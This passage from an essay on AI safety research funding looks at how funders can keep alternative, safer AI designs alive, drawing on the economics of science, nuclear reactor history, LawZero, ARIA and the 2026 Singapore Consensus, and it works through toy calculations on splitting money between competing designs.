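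Funders can also pay researchers to change direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the NIH had to offer scientists substantial expected funding to get them to work on even slightly different topics, although the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have made up for the cost. Most AI safety researchers have built their skills on transformers, so a small funding call for alternative designs will probably attract mostly people who already wanted to work on them.

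Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) asked when research belongs in a university and when in a firm. Scientists like choosing their own questions, so a university can pay them less but cannot keep them on one line of work. A firm pays more and directs them. Suppose a product worth 100 needs two successful steps. At each step a firm spends 10 and succeeds 40% of the time, while a university spends 6 and succeeds 30% of the time. The firm does better at the last step, with an expected gain of 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 against the university's 24. Success at the first step is therefore worth 30, and the university does better at that step, with an expected gain of 0.3 × 30 − 6 = 3 against the firm's 2.

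This division of labour fails when computing is expensive. If each step also needs chips costing 5, the last step is worth 25 to the firm, and the first step loses 3.5 at the university and 5 at the firm. Neither will start without a subsidy, even though the finished product would be worth 100. The example also assumes that the firm collects the full 100, which a company selling safety probably would not.

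### Six conditions and how AI meets them

These studies and histories suggest six conditions that help a rival design survive. The biology study measured two of them, long-term funding and tolerance of failure, but only together. Support for the other four comes from a few histories and economic reasoning.

Long-term funding matters because a rival design looks worst at the beginning. Alternative AI designs mostly lack such funding: ARIA's cancelled award would have lasted two years, and LawZero's government money has no announced schedule. Fast progress in AI also makes long commitments harder to keep, since a plan can look outdated after one new generation of models. In the biology study, the institute could commit for five years partly because it funded people, who could drop a failing idea without losing their salaries.

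An alternative design that needs training also needs computing power that product teams can't take away. The amount depends on the research question, and the small-scale comparison LawZero plans takes far less than training a frontier model. Unlike a typical university group, LawZero will have its own chips.

Freedom to publish lets other people learn from failures as well as successes. The American reactor demonstrations gave later engineers a record of what had gone wrong with sodium and organic coolants, whereas an AI lab that abandons a safer architecture doesn't have to tell anyone. Independent researchers are freer to publish, but a useful design may also help somebody build a more dangerous system, which is why ARIA wanted its new institution to work in a secure environment.

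Tolerance of failure depends as much on what researchers expect as on the written terms. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Pierre Azoulay told MIT News. The biology institute became stricter over time, with its second review depending much more on performance than its first. Frontier labs routinely tolerate failed experiments, but a failed training run on a new architecture uses chips that could have improved the next product. A public funder can absorb such a failure more easily, provided its ministers can also accept it.

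A rival design needs a buyer or a rule that rewards demonstrable safety. The Navy did something similar for light water by paying for a compact reactor before any electricity company wanted one. A rival AI design could also start with a customer for whom mistakes are unusually expensive, such as a power grid operator. But a design tends to keep reflecting its first buyer's needs. If the first customers for a safety guardrail care mostly about fast answers, its makers will get better at speed. The new state laws do not yet reward a safer design, because a developer's duties are the same whichever design it uses.

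The last condition is a route into the systems people use, without which scientific success would not be enough. AI offers fairly good routes. A guardrail can attach to another company's model, and verified software can run almost anywhere. A predictor trained from scratch is harder to get into use, because its developers must either compete with the labs' models or persuade a lab to adopt it.

### What researchers jointly ask for

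The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the widest recent agreement on what to fund. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contributors want governments and companies to increase spending on safety research faster, because investment in capabilities still outpaces it.

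The priorities include alternative designs, such as using AI systems without goals as guardrails for agents and building systems guaranteed to meet their specification, for example through verified programs or world models with formal guarantees. They also include pretraining filters, as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and LawZero's executive director and Hooker both contributed, so it is less surprising that alternatives were included than that the labs agreed to them.

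Most of the priorities nevertheless concern today's models, including harder tests, better monitoring and faster responses to incidents. The consensus is framed as a scientific agreement, not a policy document, so a government could spend its whole budget on evaluations and still be following it. The contributors also give a reason to do roughly that, arguing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that new methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This argument supports the last two conditions more than it supports long-term funding for a new design.

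Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, put more weight on independent research. They think industry is unlikely to develop a science of safe AI on its own and ask governments to support it. They also observe that drug and nuclear companies often spend more on safety than on performance. Regulators can keep those companies' products off the market, so the comparison supports a similar regulator for AI at least as well as it supports more grants.

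### When diversity costs more than lock-in

A safer design may never catch up, even if it improves more for the same money. In the example at the start, B gains twice as much as A from each unit of money. If companies put 100 units a year into A, B falls further behind if it gets less than 50. LawZero's public funding is far less than half of what a frontier lab spends. The gap matters only for designs that have to keep up with frontier models, such as a guardrail for frontier agents.

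Dividing the money can also leave every design too weak. Suppose a funder has ten units and does not know whether B will gain 2 per unit or only 0.5. Putting everything into A gives a design worth 20. Splitting the money equally gives a best design worth 18 if B improves fast and 15 if it improves slowly, so splitting is worse in both cases.

A short test does better than an equal split. The funder spends two units on B, sees how much it improves, and puts the other eight into whichever design has the better prospects. The result is 28 if B learns fast and 18 if it does not. On average, this beats spending all ten units on A if the chance that B learns fast is above 20%. But if four untried designs each get two units, only two units remain. Even if one of the four learns as fast as B, it ends up worth 16, less than the 20 from spending everything on A.

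How many rivals to support therefore depends on how much a fair test costs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests one way a hypothetical American government project could organise support for several approaches. Each safety approach would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

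A cheap test on small models is useful only if its results hold at large scale, and in AI they sometimes do not. As models grew, Anthropic's SoLU design lost most of its benefit and token-level data filtering became more effective, so a funder who looked only at small models would have overestimated SoLU and underestimated filtering.
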